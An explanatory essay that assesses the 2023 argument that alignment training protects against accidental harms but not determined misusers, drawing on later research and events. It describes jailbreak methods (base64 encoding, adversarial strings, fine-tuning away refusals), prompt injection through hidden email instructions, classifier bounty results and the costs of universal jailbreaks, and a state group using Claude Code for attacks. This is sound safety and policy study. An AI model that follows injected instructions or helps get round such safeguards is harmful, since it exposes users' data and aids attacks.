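# Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar on model alignment: protection against accidents, not misuse

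## What the 2023 essay argues

A large language model learns to predict the next word from a vast body of text, some of which is abusive, prejudiced or dangerous. Developers who turn such a model into a chatbot therefore train it again to answer politely and decline some requests. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they rate more highly. In December 2023, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosopher Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that this additional training protects ordinary users from harm they did not ask for. They thought it was close to useless against people who mean harm and have some skill or money, and they wanted society to build its defences against those people elsewhere.

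Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs the Center for Information Technology Policy, according to the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Sayash Kapoor is his colleague and regular co-author. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, founded the MINT Lab, which studies AI with philosophical and computational methods. Lazar (2023) announced the essay on 2 December in *AI Snake Oil post on Model Alignment*. The essay appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later renamed AI as Normal Technology in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

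ChatGPT was a year old at the time, and researchers had spent much of that year getting it and its rivals to misbehave. Casper, Davies and colleagues reviewed these failures in July in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They concluded that RLHF had not made models robust against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. They also concluded that it had not stopped prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. They recommended several layers of safety measures.

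OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive things or helping with crimes, but users still found many ways around its safeguards, including writing requests in base 64, a standard encoding for computer data. Some commentators worried that if the leading companies could not control a chatbot, they were unlikely to control a system where a single failure would be a disaster. Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute had coordinated an open letter asking for a "pause" on "giant AI experiments", and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, estimates that safety fears have dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar accepted that people could bypass trained refusals but denied that this was a reason for alarm.

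### How a model learns to refuse

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard training method. A raw model only continues text. Given the start of a sentence about the president in 2006, it will supply a name and then produce fragments of web pages. So developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it replies as an assistant would.

Human ratings come next. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected them. At each turn of a conversation, a paid worker saw two possible replies and chose one. Workers asking for ordinary help picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to bait the model into harmful behavior, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The first round yielded about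 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any reply. If one reply scores Δ points above another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is two points. In the last step, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want and a model can learn to get high scores with replies people don't want.

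An example comes from a related method in which an AI, working from a short list of written principles, replaces the human judges of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model trained only for helpfulness to help them hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an invented app. When told to criticise and rewrite its reply, the model answered that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Further training on many such rewrites teaches the model to decline from the start. Under ordinary RLHF, human raters would instead mark the reply with the app as the more harmful of a pair, and the reward model would apply that judgement to requests no rater had seen.

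This training makes some of the chatbot's replies much more likely than others. The unlikely replies remain possible, though, and anyone who can retrain the model can reverse the change. Much of the essay's argument against relying on refusals depends on this.

### What counts as model alignment

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar define "model alignment" narrowly, as technical methods that modify the model itself, as opposed to "sociotechnical" ways of reducing harm, which work through the people, institutions and products around it. They focus on RLHF but extend the argument to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and to prompt crafting, in which the developer steers the model with written instructions. All three come after the model's initial training on raw text. The authors cite evidence that methods applied this late have built-in weaknesses. They add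 that changing the initial training might work better, though the model could lose abilities that legitimate users need.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar do not analyze filters in which a separate model checks inputs or outputs, though they are willing to call filtering an alignment technique too. Their essay therefore doesn't rule out that a company could protect a jailbreakable model with effective filters.

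### Accidental harm to ordinary users

The most favourable claim Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make for model alignment is that it has "largely solved" the problem of models producing toxic text for people who did not want it. They write that releasing something like ChatGPT to the general public would have been unthinkable until 2021. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could already write a homework essay, but it repeated and amplified the stereotypes in its training text.

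Their example comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), in which GPT-3 completed the words "Two Muslims walked into a" a hundred times. Sixty-six of the completions were violent. The completions stayed violent even when the researchers changed the prompt so that the two walked into a mosque to worship peacefully. This is an accident in the essay's sense because a user could get such completions without doing anything wrong.

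OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on human feedback and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported less toxic output, and their raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Narayanan and his co-authors credit RLHF with creating a multi-billion-dollar industry. They contrast this with Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released a couple of weeks before ChatGPT. Its public demo lasted three days, according to Snoswell and Burgess (2022) in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. The OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022) reports that users had got racist remarks and dangerous misinformation from it. Galactica is a slightly awkward example, though, because it failed largely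 by stating falsehoods confidently, and Casper and his co-authors list invented facts among the faults that RLHF has not fixed.

The essay's "largely solved" claim holds up for the crude toxicity that kept GPT-3 away from consumers, but it was too generous about subtler prejudice. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the GPT-3 test two months before the essay came out. InstructGPT gave few violent completions when the prompt contained the word "Muslim", but the rate of violence rose several-fold when the researchers instead used made-up names typical of each religion. The newer ChatGPT did much worse than InstructGPT on the plain word, though still better than GPT-3, partly because the researchers counted violence more strictly. A user who types a common Muslim name is not an adversary, so these results count against the claim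 on its own terms.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar acknowledge that RLHF is hard to get right and that some aligned chatbots have been harmful anyway. They add that no training can rescue a product whose basic idea is creepy. They also doubt that a purely technical remedy will be enough for graver accidents, such as those that software agents acting on their own might cause. However, they say that nobody jailbreaks a chatbot by accident, and they find it silly to hold the developer responsible for insults that a user has tricked the model into producing.

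### A teenager, a scammer and a government

The essay distinguishes casual from determined misusers. Casual misusers are everyday users of a product who occasionally try to do harm, with no special skill or budget. Determined misusers have the skill, money or persistence to alter a model, defeat its safeguards or train another. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar think model alignment is useful against casual misusers, as one defence among several, but "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget.

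A teenager who wants to bully a classmate with dozens of messages that seem to come from different people may find that a chatbot refuses to help. She could look for a jailbreak, but she will not install and modify an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) because, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar write, "regular people use products, not technologies". A product gives its maker many more ways to stop her. For instance, researchers had found that changing the sampling temperature, a setting for how random the choice of words is, can defeat a model's alignment, but most chatbots do not offer that setting. Certain nonsensical strings of characters can also break a refusal, but the company can scan every message for them and act against the account. App stores could require such monitoring, as they already require basic moderation from social media apps. All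 of these measures can be evaded, but they do not have to be perfect to stop a teenager.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar add that alignment strengthens the other defences, but they don't explain how. Presumably a refusal forces the user into odd, repeated attempts, which show up in the logs. This part of the argument is weak where it assumes that a model without refusals will stay inconvenient to use. Someone could put one behind a simple website that the teenager could use as easily as a commercial product.

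If a chatbot refuses to help a scammer produce a stream of fraudulent websites, he can pay someone a modest sum to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further until it stops refusing. He may not even need to pay, since people had already released models altered in this way. Closed models, which stay on the company's own computers, might also be vulnerable to fine-tuning, according to research that was recent at the time. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that even a worldwide ban on new open models would not help, because the models already released are good enough for scams and disinformation. That leaves defending the places that such people attack. The essay names social media as the place to fight disinformation. It doesn't name one for scams, but the same reasoning would point to email filters and fraud checks.

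A government looking for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers, can train its own model, at a cost that Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar describe as falling exponentially. Refusals by ChatGPT would not stop such a government, so they propose protecting the codebases it would search.

The argument depends on misusers being able to get an equally useful model elsewhere. It would hold even if ChatGPT's refusals were unbreakable, but it weakens where misusers can't get such a model. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar answer the regulation objection only for harms that don't require an advanced model, which leaves out groups or individuals who need the best model available and can't afford to train one. They mention a terrorist group asking how to build a bomb, but they put it in the same category as the scammer, and their remark that existing open models suffice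 is about disinformation and scams. The heading also makes a stronger claim than the text beneath it, where they write that alignment "may be useless" against these weaker adversaries.

Others working on AI policy still hoped that alignment research would help with misuse. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, published the same month but not in response to the essay, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advised governments and other public-interest bodies to support the kinds of alignment work that reduce accident or misuse risks. The essay's 2024 sequel, *AI safety is not a model property*, conceded a few exceptions. It is important that models refuse to produce sexual abuse imagery of children, because such imagery is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Another exception is copyrighted material that a model has memorised and repeats. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor,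 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still treat alignment as one part of a wide portfolio of defences.

### Software security or content moderation

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar think people who panic over a newly published jailbreak are treating it like a software security failure, when most chatbot failures are more like failures of content moderation. In software security, a single failure can be catastrophic and impossible to undo, as when a company loses its data. In content moderation, the work of removing bad posts from social media, a single failure usually does little harm, though many together can do real damage.

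Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar accept that models with access to personal data raise a security problem. Their example is Bard, the chatbot Google had connected to Gmail and Google Docs. An attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions, and when the model reads the email, it treats the instructions as the user's own and hands over private information. The victim has done nothing wrong and may never notice. They call prompt injection a serious risk and say that relying mainly on model alignment in such products is "extremely dubious". This is a large concession, because the attack harms an ordinary user but comes from a determined attacker, so the contrast in the essay's title does not settle how much protection alignment gives.

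For a plain chatbot that produces nasty text, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar prefer the comparison with content moderation, which favours alignment. Social media companies mostly react after the fact, with much exhausting manual work and some simple automation, such as matching new posts against fingerprints of known bad ones. An aligned model can recognise some harmful requests that its developers never thought of. They liken its grasp of what matters morally in a situation to that of a very good doctoral student in philosophy. If alignment fails, the worst outcome is a return to what moderators already do, which is to read the logs and block offenders. That fallback exists only where a company runs the model and keeps logs, so it is not available for downloaded models.

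Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar do not expect the moderation comparison to last. They write that alignment will matter more as AI systems gain autonomy and people use them where more is at stake, and that failures may then have serious consequences. They leave open whether present methods will become more secure or run into inherent limits, and they welcome researchers' continued search for weaknesses. They discuss AI that pursues its own goals only in a footnote, because they think well-resourced people will be dangerous sooner. They advise against relying on model alignment at all to address catastrophic risks until fundamental breakthroughs produce new techniques.

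## Whether model safeguards stop determined misusers

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar thought determined misusers could get around a chatbot's refusals by training their own model, altering an open-weight one, or defeating the safeguards of a closed one. Safeguards could be said to "stop" such people if they make misuse impossible, increase the resources it takes, or delay it long enough for others to prepare. Hardly any developers claim the first, so the evidence since 2023 is mostly about the other two.

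Safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude don't affect someone who trains a model from scratch, so the essay is right about that person almost by definition. But few misusers can train their own model. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* describes an assessment of the threat up to 2027 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which expects only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models. Most other groups will use models someone else made, so the safeguards on those models still matter.

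### How classifiers protect closed models

Developers have worked hard on filters since 2023. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic began with a written list of what a model may help with, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many sample conversations of both kinds, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks.

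They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's reply as it appears. After each word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and the reply stops if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to try to break the system, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had counted, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

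They spent roughly 4,700 hours on it (plausibly between 3,200 and 7,400), and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a good answer about one of them helps a beginner little. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present a slightly more detailed version of this calculation, only as an illustration. It probably overstates how well the safeguards work, since an attacker who gets stuck can try again, look in a textbook or ask a different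 model.

This first system was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a prepared set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, although no human attackers had worked on that version specifically.

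A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a stronger system that needs less computation. It evaluates each reply together with the prompt that produced it. A simple classifier, called a probe, calculates a probability of harm from a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal numbers as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the chatbot already produces those numbers. If the probe flags an exchange, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model checks it too, and the final score combines both results.

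The new classifiers needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, they flagged one request in 2,000. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break them, this time with eight questions. They found one serious weakness after 30 hours but no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have turned up three or four serious weaknesses, so finding one is encouraging but could be partly luck.

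Cunningham and colleagues do not claim to have made misuse impossible. Further testing of the previous generation had produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Twenty-seven hours of skilled work is a real obstacle for a hobbyist but a minor one for an intelligence service.

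### Trained refusals on their own

The same research supports the essay's claim about model alignment. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their bounty programme on models with different protections. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison puts safety training at a slight disadvantage, because participants had often reworded their questions until they looked innocent. But the 86% success rate in the later test was also against a model protected only by its safety training.

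Researchers are still trying to make the model itself more resistant. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons on examples of principled behaviour and attached them to models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the best add-ons, their main test model resisted about 30 percentage points more of the long, adaptive jailbreak attempts, but it also refused 10 to 18 points more of the harmless requests in tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Even if larger models benefit as much, developers can rely on such add-ons only while they control how their models run.

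### What it costs to break different models

Anthropic designed and ran the classifier tests itself. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that had earlier helped test Anthropic's classifiers, published an outside comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks.

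FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. It cost $58 to jailbreak Grok across all the fields tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI says that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and that it tested a representative set of attacks rather than all of them. So $14,000 is only a rough measure of difficulty, but it is still far more than the "small budget" that Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar thought would make model alignment pointless.

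Good safeguards can make dangerous help much harder to get from a chatbot. The claim that a company can do little to stop determined misusers from getting such help therefore now looks wrong for weapons questions put to the best-protected models. Readers could easily have taken that claim from the essay, but it is broader than what the essay argued. The results do not refute the essay as written, since the strongest of them come from classifiers, which it did not analyse.

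But the FAR.AI comparison also strengthens the essay's argument that misusers can go elsewhere. Someone who fails with Claude can try Grok, so for any task that both models can do, a misuser only has to break the easier one. FAR.AI, unlike the essay, concludes that every developer should adopt defences that the best-protected companies already use, and it has published a minimum standard for them. That could work for the handful of companies that run leading closed models, but not for models that anyone can download.

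Anthropic, whose model did well in the comparison, has since become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models, so it is giving up revenue to wait for better filters, though the announcement is no evidence that they will work. The pause makes sense only if the new models would help misusers do things they can't already do with other tools, which Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar disputed only for scams and disinformation.

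### How long until open models catch up

Guarding or withholding a closed model delays misusers only until an open-weight model can do the same things. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay at six to twelve months, citing work from 2024. The delay may have shortened since. A mid-2026 article in Lawfare describes Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January, one to two months after the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Release dates therefore understate the delay for the hardest work, but for more routine work a closed model's safeguards may delay misusers by only a month or two.

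Once a model's weights are public, its trained refusals offer very little protection. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo existing methods for making a finished model resist tampering. The essay's example of a scammer who pays someone to remove a model's refusals is still realistic.

The essay suggested that changes to a model's initial training might hold up better, and O'Brien and colleagues tested that idea by removing dangerous knowledge from the training text. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A list of technical terms flagged about one document in twelve. The stricter version of the filter discarded all of these, while a milder version, in the last stage of training, used a classifier to recheck them and keep the harmless ones. The filtering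 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text.

These models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the targeted biology but equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the other safeguards but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in these models.

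O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred training steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. They think the greater obstacle may be finding good training material. The harmless stand-in material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack.

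In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used filtering and also regularly interrupted the initial training to push the model away from predicting the unwanted text correctly. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted text. At about a billion parameters, their model needed 20 times as much further training as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with size.

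However, the suppressed model still caught up after about two million tokens and the filtered one after about 100,000, both far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien's models withstood. The studies used different models and measures (predicting medical text versus answering biology questions), so the figures don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how durable filtering is in general. Glarou and Jaggi also found that their model got worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. This supports the essay's concern that changes to initial training could make models less useful to legitimate users.

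Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. It is not yet known whether the results from language models apply to biological models. Some leading chatbot developers have also mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

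Filtering training data is best suited to preventing misuse that depends on rare knowledge. It could make it more expensive to adapt an open model to give weapons advice, and so extend the delay that safeguards on closed models provide. It would do little to stop scammers, because writing a fraudulent website takes the same skills as writing an honest one.

### Which models attackers use

Some state hackers have used commercial models, although the essay argued that governments did not need ChatGPT. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-linked group had used Claude. In a summary of Anthropic's threat reports, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a state-sponsored actor that turned the coding tool Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform. Evidently, a government's ability to build its own model does not stop its hackers from preferring a better or more convenient one.

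Claude's safeguards did not prevent the misuse in this case, but Anthropic could discover and report it because the group was using a model on the company's own systems. Mishcon de Reya adds that the most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they do. Less skilled attackers also benefit. Anthropic analyzed people who had misused its models and found that carrying out every stage of a cyberattack no longer takes the highest technical skill.

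By late 2026 British officials were seeing attackers use both open and closed models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that these hacks were increasing across sectors. According to the agency, quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combine software originally written for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs use a company's model, so these resellers sell access to closed models without the company's permission.

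The use of open models in these attacks is what one would expect from the essay's argument. The trade in illicit access to closed models fits it less well, because nobody would pay for a closed model if free ones were always as good. Requests made through resold access presumably still pass through any classifiers the company runs, but banning an account is less effective when the attacker can buy access to another.

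Martin also reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of these tools. The NCSC said that the attackers were finding familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, not exploiting new kinds, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

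## Where defences against misuse should sit

Good security practice protects an organisation whichever model its attackers use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended relying on this kind of defence in their March 2024 sequel, *AI safety is not a model property*. They and Lazar had argued in the 2023 essay that determined people can get around a model's refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor added in the sequel that many misusers don't need to, because their requests look the same as honest ones.

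### Requests that look innocent

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive ones, tailored to a particular person using public information. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and that she needs to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the phisher never has to show the model. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, and marketers would lose a useful tool.

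Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests for persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from phishers, and the phishers' requests read like the rest. Any rule based on the text alone will refuse the same share of both groups. To refuse 90% of the phishing requests, the company must also refuse 899,100 of the 999,000 honest ones, and 100 phishing requests would still get through. A better classifier would not help, because it would read the same text. Phishers sometimes reveal their purpose, such as by asking for a fake message from a bank, but a careful one can leave such details out of the request and add them to the email later.

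Narayanan and Kapoor think disinformation works the same way. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. A propagandist can therefore ask a scrupulously truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

Their other example is biology. Information on how to create pathogens is already online, they argue, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model could help with those steps, but most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure of not helping one, it would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

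This example is weaker than the phishing one. A phisher can get what he needs from a single request, while someone building a weapon has to ask many questions, whose purpose may be clear only when they are read together. Anthropic's later classifiers resisted most attacks on weapons questions while flagging very little ordinary traffic. Developers can evidently block some dangerous questions about biology without blocking them all, though a patient misuser who asked only general questions would be harder to stop.

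### Reviewing accounts instead of requests

Narayanan and Kapoor see one notable safety advantage in closed models: the company can look back through its logs to identify malicious users. They think this is far easier than building safety into the model. A reviewer can look at hundreds of queries from one account together and sometimes match them to a real attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter people.

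Extra queries can make a phisher much easier to identify. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a phisher, and a phisher's account is five times as likely as an honest one to send a certain kind of query, such as a request for an urgent email in another company's name. If the queries are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a phisher by five, so after n queries the odds are 5^n to 999. One query raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.5%, but five raise it to about 76%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not an automatic ban, because about a quarter of the accounts with this record would be honest.

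In practice the evidence would build up more slowly. An honest marketing agency might send the same kind of query all day, so a reviewer would learn little more from five such queries than from one. A phisher can also spread his queries over many accounts, or buy access from a reseller whose account mixes the queries of many customers.

Two months before the sequel, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more detailed scheme for keeping AI from helping people make weapons, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They assumed that models would remain easy to jailbreak and that a group would need at least hundreds of answers to get much help with a biological weapon. Under their scheme, a company would remove biology from its general model's training data and offer a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had proved their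 identity. Several AI monitors would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone the experts caught and report them to the FBI.

This scheme can work even if its monitors miss most dangerous queries. If they catch each one with a probability of only 5%, someone who needs 100 queries has a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of getting caught before finishing. But if ten very good answers were enough, the chance would be about 40%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that so few answers would help much, but they acknowledge that their argument may depend on this. They also note that if more than 200 people tried, one might finish without being caught, so they suggest that the company tighten its checks or close the service once more than three FBI investigations are open.

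They treat cybercrime differently because AI mainly makes hackers' labour cheaper. A company that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might tolerate up to 100,000 criminal queries, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many.

The scheme avoids part of the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor later described. A general model can refuse biology questions with little loss to biologists if they can ask another model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) extends the idea to other risky subjects. It proposes sorting a model's output into risk categories and checking facts about the user that are hard to fake, such as an institutional affiliation. Such checks suit biology, where many legitimate users belong to a laboratory or university. They would do much less against phishing, because almost anyone can have an honest reason to write an email.

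None of this works on a model that someone has downloaded, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would cover companies that run open models for customers, but criminals who run models on their own hardware are unlikely to report themselves.

### Choosing the place for each harm

Because the model lacks the context to recognise misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences against it where attackers use the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses have caught phishing for about two decades, and they work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

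They also want to change red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They argue that any model can be misused, so instead of testing whether misuse is possible, testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to prepare. They recommend that outside groups lead this work because developers have a reason to avoid it. A developer that discovered its model could carry out a cyberattack would have to admit to releasing it knowingly.

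Finally, they recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. They and many co-authors had recently applied this test to open models and found a low marginal risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but a substantial one from intimate images made without the subject's consent.

A reader commenting on the sequel in AI Snake Oil objected that a company shouldn't make a new product as unsafe as existing ones. This is a fair point about a company's responsibilities, but marginal risk is still useful for predicting whether a refusal will prevent any harm. Refusing to repeat the first page of a web search, for example, prevents very little. Another weakness of marginal risk is that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of reassuring assessments can end with a very dangerous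 model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also corrected their argument about intimate images, which they had first given as an example of content that a model should refuse whatever the context. A reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person depicted has consented. It can refuse nonconsensual images only by refusing all intimate images, just as it can refuse phishing emails only by refusing all emails. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, but they still think a blanket refusal of intimate images is worthwhile, because wrongly refusing one does much less harm than wrongly refusing an email.

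The correction weakens the sequel's general claim. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even where the model lacks context, then the decision about where a defence belongs also depends on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much honest use they block. GovAI, a research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. It prefers targeted measures where possible, but thinks that even fairly blunt limits on a system's capabilities may be justified if the potential harm is severe.

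Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes about AI and law, replied to the sequel in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought it made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it or the setting in which people use it. In his view, the choice takes care, and blanket statements that exclude either option don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's title comes close to such a statement, but they allowed exceptions and wrote that aligning models was not useless. Their treatment of intimate images fits O'Keefe's case-by-case rule better than it fits their title.

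### Claude Mythos and the June ban

Narayanan and Kapoor developed these ideas in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It sets out a worldview in which AI is a general-purpose technology whose economic effects arrive slowly because organisations take time to adopt it. Their argument about misuse doesn't rely on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. As they explained on the Institute's website in 2026, it depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand attacks and adapt to them.

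Anthropic soon provided a test of this view when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) describes the model as general-purpose in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year.

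Anthropic gave early access to organisations that maintain widely used software. The partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike, and the stated aim was to give defenders a "head start". Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks used the private version to find and patch vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. They don't give the number of patches, but they think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks.

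Project Glasswing combined a downstream defence with a temporary restriction on the model, so that defenders could patch their software first. Trained refusals would have been a poor substitute because a defender and an attacker can ask the same question about the same code, which supports the context argument. The project also reveals a gap in the sequel. Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities, published what it found and held the model back, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had expected developers to prefer not to look because they would have no way to prevent misuse of what they found.

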